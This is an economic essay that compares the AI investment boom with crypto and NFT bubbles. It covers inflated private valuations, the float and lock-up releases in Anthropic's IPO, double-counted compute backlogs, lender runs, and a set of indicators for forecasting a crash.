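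The difference can become visible when a company lists on the stock market or someone buys it. In the third quarter of 2026, 15 "unicorns" (start-ups that investors had valued at $1 billion or more) listed or were sold, and 10 of them fetched less than their last private valuation, according to EconoTimes' *Most Unicorn Exit Valuations Were Below Latest Private Financing Valuations*. Those private valuations excluded the money raised in the last round, and including it would have made them higher, so at least as many companies would have fallen short. But the figures are not specific to AI, and a struggling company may be more willing to accept a low offer.

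In the largest AI listing, by contrast, the company's valuation rose slightly. At the $83 offer price in November 2026, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, including roughly $118 billion of new money. Without the new money, the valuation was about $990 billion, up from the $965 billion at which investors had valued the company in May, according to Anthropic (2026). But companies choose when to list, so the strongest may list first.

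Private share sales also have a problem that NFT sales mostly lack: the price may come with special terms. If someone buys the company, new investors often get their money back before other shareholders. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up on these terms, which gives it a headline valuation of $1 billion. If the start-up later sells for $300 million, the investor still gets $100 million, and the owners of the other 90% share $200 million. An ordinary share lacks this protection, so it was worth less than the investor paid per share.

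Some AI start-ups also sell shares at two prices within weeks and announce only the higher valuation. Ineffable Intelligence, which has no product or revenue, raised $11 million at a valuation of $55 million before the new money. About a month later it raised $1.1 billion at $4 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese reprint of a Forbes article. Its headline valuation was $5.1 billion, the $4 billion plus the new money. If it issued no other shares in between, the average price investors paid across the two rounds implies a value of about $3.2 billion.

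The space data center company Starcloud sold shares at a valuation of $250 million and then, days later, at $1.1 billion, according to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*. Carta, which keeps shareholder records for start-ups, had counted only 20 such two-price deals in six to twelve months, with more of them in late 2025 (Foley & Lardner's *The Art of the Two-Step*). More recently, the AI company Baseten was reportedly about to raise $2 billion in a two-price round at a valuation of up to $30 billion, up from $13 billion in June (Dina 2026, *Baseten valuation could hit $30bn in a $2bn, two-price round*).

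These deals are not necessarily deceptive. Sequoia, an early investor in Ineffable, reportedly put most of its money in at the higher price, and one of its partners said that later investors had offered that price freely. But employees who join after the announcement get share options priced closer to the headline valuation than to the average.

We can be more confident that the bias in reported valuations carries over to AI than that it fools investors and drives new investment there. Huang and Goetzmann cite laboratory experiments in which people ignored missing data, so the mistake isn't unique to crypto. But professional venture investors know about special terms and failed companies, and nobody seems to have tested how well they allow for them.

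### Anthropic's small float

Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, only about 8.4% of the company, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at just over $97, still 17% above it, although US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $82.79 by 25 November and were back at $111.78 on 2 December, according to Lee's *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (2026).

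That one-week recovery added almost $390 billion to the whole company's value, about four times what the public paid for shares in the offering. We would expect large swings when few shares are available to trade. But that number hardly changed during the week, so it can't explain why the price fell and then recovered.

The float will grow soon. Staff could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and up to 303 million more can be sold from 15 December. Three further releases would bring the total to about 2.75 billion by 2 February 2027, although Lee found that sources disagree about the date of the last one. Another 1.7 billion become available for sale shortly after Anthropic publishes its annual results.

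MarketWatch's columnist expects this supply to lower the price. He assumes that investors have not already allowed for a published schedule. Token prices often fell before an unlock, so any fall in Anthropic's price may also come in the weeks before each release, but it should be smaller. One reason is that traders can bet against listed shares, though borrowing them may be difficult while the float is small, as it was with Palm. The December release is also only about a third of the 857 million shares traded on Anthropic's first day.

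A lower share price would affect the compute build-out mainly by making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. The float theory adds little for a long-listed company such as Nvidia, whose shares trade freely.

### Counting the same promise twice

Suppose an AI laboratory promises a cloud company $100 billion for computing. The cloud company rents some of that capacity from a neocloud for $60 billion, and the neocloud orders $40 billion of chips. The three suppliers' backlogs of signed orders add up to $200 billion, but the laboratory will pay only $100 billion. Adding up the backlogs counts some of the same money more than once, the mistake that inflated total value locked in DeFi.

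Total value locked rises automatically with the price of ether, whereas a backlog grows only when someone signs a contract. Share prices can still affect the backlog, because a laboratory with a higher valuation can raise more money and promise to spend more.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for computing power by buyer.

| Buyer | Signed contracts |
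|---|---|
| OpenAI | $730.4 billion |
| Anthropic | $671.5 billion |
| Microsoft | $70.9 billion |
| Meta | $65.2 billion |

Microsoft also sells computing to both laboratories, so some of its purchases may be to fill their orders. Even if all of its purchases were, removing them would cut the $1.57 trillion total by less than 5%. Adding chip makers' orders to the total would double-count much more money.

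A more serious problem is that so many suppliers depend on the same two customers. All of Oracle's roughly $300 billion in the tally comes from OpenAI, as does most of Microsoft's similar amount. Accounting rules don't fix this, because a backlog figure that follows them, like a company's own figure, can include a promise from a customer that has promised more than it can pay. The two figures can also be nearly the same. *Revenue Backlog vs RPO* (Sean, 2026) puts CoreWeave's own backlog figure at $132.5 billion on 30 September 2026 and the figure under accounting rules at $132.3 billion.

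On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the roughly $70 billion investors had been hearing. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell 8% during the day, Oracle's 6% and Nvidia's 3%. The gap apparently came from how revenue was defined, since OpenAI leaves out sales through cloud partners and Anthropic includes them. The timing doesn't prove that the news caused the falls, but it is consistent with investors seeing these companies' backlogs as dependent on OpenAI.

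OpenAI's contracts come to about 15 times its annualized revenue and Anthropic's to about 10 times. The contracts last for years, so fast-growing companies might be able to pay. Some contracts also allow cancellation. AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave the main ones if a supplier seriously breaches them. OpenAI has not published these details.

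### Paying for growth

Terra paid people to save with it and covered the cost by selling tokens at high prices. AI laboratories also pay for growth by selling shares. Anthropic raised about $118 billion this way in November. If laboratories charge less than their services cost, high share prices may be supporting the user numbers that investors cite to justify those prices.

Anchor owed about 19.5% a year on every deposit, so each new one added to its losses. An AI company's cost per customer, however, can fall. Suppose an AI service charges each customer $20 a month and spends $30 serving them. If that cost halves within a year, the $10 loss per customer becomes a $5 profit. This won't happen if competitors force the price down just as fast, or if customers use twice as much for the same fee.

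Long contracts also limit how much a laboratory can save. Lee puts Anthropic's non-cancelable commitments at $498 billion, which is 7.3 times the company's annualized revenue and higher than AIStockWire's figure. Anthropic must pay several suppliers agreed minimums whether or not it uses the computing, so if demand fell short, cheaper computing would not reduce those minimums.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies can cover their costs. Anthropic reported a positive adjusted operating income in mid-2026, according to *The AI boom is best described as a real technology* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Adjusted figures leave out some costs, so they are weak evidence that prices cover all costs.

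Terra also failed because its customers had little reason to stay without the subsidy. A company that has built an AI model into its daily work may be more likely to stay, or it may find it easy to switch to a cheaper model. We can't tell how much demand depends on low prices until prices rise.

### Newcomers, funds and boards

People bought crypto after its price had risen, and lucky NFT buyers went on to buy slightly more. Both findings could apply to AI shares, since neither depends on how a blockchain works. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That gave newcomers an easy way to buy AI shares, but the allocation doesn't show why they bought.

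The evidence about some funds' motives is better. The article on Ineffable describes investors who missed investing in OpenAI and Anthropic and now pay high prices for young laboratories, hoping to find the next company like them. Some also expect to resell their shares at a profit while demand is strong. These motives resemble extrapolation, though even a cautious fund might pay for a small chance of a huge success.

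Company boards may overinvest without extrapolating at all. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, models AI as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. A standard textbook contest shows why this leads to waste. Suppose several companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If n companies each maximize their own expected profit,

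total spending = $100 billion × (n − 1) / n

Two companies competing for a prize spend $50 billion in total, and five competing for the same prize spend $80 billion. Each company gains by outspending the others, but the extra spending mostly changes who gets the prize.

In the BIS model, investment can also make the technology more productive. Based on figures from company accounts and disclosed deals, the model estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand responds less to lower prices. Both estimates assume that a few companies will dominate, and the race is less wasteful if many can prosper.

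High spending by boards is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation. A better test would be whether companies raise their spending plans after AI share prices rise, even when their customers' demand has not changed.

### Slower runs

A run can start whenever people who withdraw first do better than those who wait. Terra's depositors could withdraw at any moment, while most lenders that finance AI investment must wait until a loan falls due. But borrowers often need new loans to repay old ones, and lenders can refuse to make them.

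Suppose a data center company owes ten lenders $100 million each, with one loan due every month, and has $250 million in cash. It can repay two lenders that refuse to renew, but not a third. The lender whose loan is due first gets all its money back by refusing, so it has little reason to renew unless it expects the others to renew too. The company could fail within three months even if its data center would have been profitable in the long run.

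Terra's large depositors could see one another withdraw, but AI lenders mostly can't see when others pull back, because loan terms are rarely public. This secrecy may slow a run at first, since lenders don't notice when others start refusing to lend. It could also spread the damage once a borrower fails, because nobody can tell which other borrowers are safe. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender, and that many long data center leases let the tenant leave early.

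Some of the money could leave faster. Private credit funds, which lend to companies in place of banks, have quadrupled their lending to AI and other information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Individual investors have been asking some of these funds for their money back. Several funds sold assets to repay them, though their contracts didn't require it. Widespread withdrawals would leave the funds with less to lend when AI borrowers need to refinance.

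In January 2026, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate and noted that share prices had far outpaced debt prices. Lenders don't share in a boom's largest gains, so their caution is consistent with a risky technology that might still pay off well for shareholders.

Another difference from Terra is the possibility of public support. Liu and colleagues point out that Terra had no deposit insurance or central bank behind it, so investors had more reason to watch for trouble and leave early. Central banks can support banks that have lent to private credit funds, but an AI company's lenders can't count on being rescued.

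### What does not carry over

About half of the NFT run-ups ended in a crash within a day. Nobody can convert that into a two-year crash rate for AI shares, because the chance of a crash doesn't grow in a fixed way with time.

NFTs generally earn no income, so most of an NFT's price depends on what the next buyer will pay, while AI companies have sales that investors can examine. Lee calculates that on 25 November Anthropic was worth 16 times its annualized revenue, or 22 times counting shares it may have to issue later. Those multiples may be too high, but growing revenue could justify them.

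The crypto estimates of wash trading don't carry over to AI investment, because they come from markets where anyone could trade with themselves under another name. Listed AI companies have audited accounts, and their shares trade on regulated exchanges. Private shares are less safe, although the crypto percentages don't apply to them either. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true* that demand for AI companies' shares before they list has created more opportunities for deceit than ever, which is a reason to check who really owns the shares.

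**Markets without short selling.** Skeptics had no practical way to bet against an NFT collection, but they can short Nvidia's stock, so optimists have less power over its price. Stocks can still stay overpriced, as they did in the dot-com boom, because short selling is expensive and risky. Private AI companies are closer to NFTs because their shares are hard to short.

Terra collapsed in a week because people could sell from anywhere at any hour. The owner of a half-built data center may need months to find a buyer. AI share prices could still fall quickly, but the construction and lending behind them would take longer to wind down.

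### What crypto cannot teach

On-chain records provide little evidence about how investors learn what a technology is worth. The BIS report cites studies in which AI often cut the time needed for particular tasks by 20% to 50%, while most estimates of the boost to economy-wide productivity growth are below one percentage point a year. Investors who raise their valuations after reading such studies may be responding sensibly.

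Some lessons about late deliveries carry over from Bitcoin mining to AI, but a mining machine is much simpler than a data center that needs its own power supply. The BIS report argues that shortages of electricity, chips and grid equipment can make overinvestment worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure future capacity and must pay even if demand is lower than expected.

Some buyers also spend for reasons other than early profit. A government may want computing capacity for its own security, and a large technology company may accept losses to avoid depending on a rival. Such spending could continue after private investors became pessimistic, or stop for political reasons that prices would not reflect.

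The largest difference between NFTs and AI is that AI's own progress changes what AI investments are worth. A better model can do more paid work on the same chips, but it can also make an older model or chip obsolete. In one scenario in the BIS report, AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas and economic growth accelerates. In another, automation moves income away from workers, who then buy less, so companies have less reason to automate further. Wallet data can't help choose between these scenarios, because NFTs don't improve in ways that could reshape the economy.

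### Is crypto the wrong comparison?

Many economists would compare AI with booms outside blockchain markets. The BIS report compares it with the canals of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the dot-com boom. In each case, a real breakthrough attracted more money than its commercial returns could justify, and investment eventually fell, bringing on a recession. Like AI, and unlike most NFT trading, these booms left useful equipment and involved companies with paying customers.

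According to a column in Gulf Times, US technology investment fell by 18.6% in the two years after the dot-com boom ended in 2000, compared with 5% after two earlier booms. Investors in past booms also lost money for different reasons. EconoFact explains that railways made canals redundant, while many dot-com companies couldn't make adequate profits from a useful technology.

Even these comparisons are imperfect, because AI chips may be outdated within years. Railways stayed useful for decades, as Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out, so a later owner could profit from an earlier investor's mistake.

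The main argument for also using crypto is that blockchain records are much more complete than records of the older booms, which makes it easier to check explanations based on newcomers or forced sales.

The historical list also has a selection problem, because people remember the booms that crashed. BCA Research's *When Capex Booms Turn Into Busts* (2025) examined several investment booms, all of which had ended badly, and predicted in November 2025 that the AI boom would end within 6 to 12 months. A year later, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled. Fortune (2026) reported that ten stock bubbles since 1900 lasted just over two and a half years on average. That average leaves out booms that never crashed, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a crash is.

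Railways and telecom networks are the better guide to how much investment might fall and what would be left afterward. On-chain records are more useful for working out how buyers, insiders and lenders might behave before and during the fall. A forecaster can use both, as long as the crash rates come from markets with assets and time scales similar to those of AI investment.

### What a forecaster could track

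Wang and Chen suggest estimating an asset's fundamental value and tracking the gap between it and the price:

gap = log(price) − log(estimated value)

A share priced at $150 with an estimated value of $100 has a gap of about 0.41. A large gap may only mean that the estimate is too low. The evidence for a bubble is stronger if the gap keeps growing while prices rise at an accelerating rate, enthusiasm becomes extreme and revenue falls short of expectations.

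The indicators below add signs based on the mechanisms that carry over at least partly to AI investment. They are not independent, because one disappointing report from OpenAI could worsen several at once. A forecaster who treated each as a separate warning would therefore become too confident.

| Indicator | Would raise concern | Would lower concern | Are the data public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices when AI start-ups list or are sold | Most are below the last private valuation | Most match or exceed it | Mostly |
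| Two-price funding rounds | They spread, and companies announce only the higher price | They become rare, or companies disclose both prices | Partly |
| Anthropic's lock-up releases | The price drops and insiders sell heavily | Buyers absorb the shares without a lasting drop | Prices yes, most holders' sales no |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's share of computing contracts | It rises above 89% | It falls as other customers sign up | Partly |
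| Laboratories' commitments relative to revenue | Commitments grow faster | Revenue grows faster | Anthropic yes, OpenAI mostly no |
| Customers' response to higher AI prices | Many leave | Most stay, and profits improve | Rarely |
| Trading in AI shares | It surges after price rises, with many new investors | It stays steady after price rises | Volume yes, investors' accounts no |
| Cost of borrowing for AI companies | It rises relative to safe debt, and lenders refuse renewals | Borrowers refinance easily | Bonds yes, private loans mostly no |
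| Withdrawals from private credit funds | Requests grow, and funds sell loans to meet them | Requests fall | Partly |
| Rents for older AI chips | They collapse as new supply arrives | They hold up after shortages ease | Partly |
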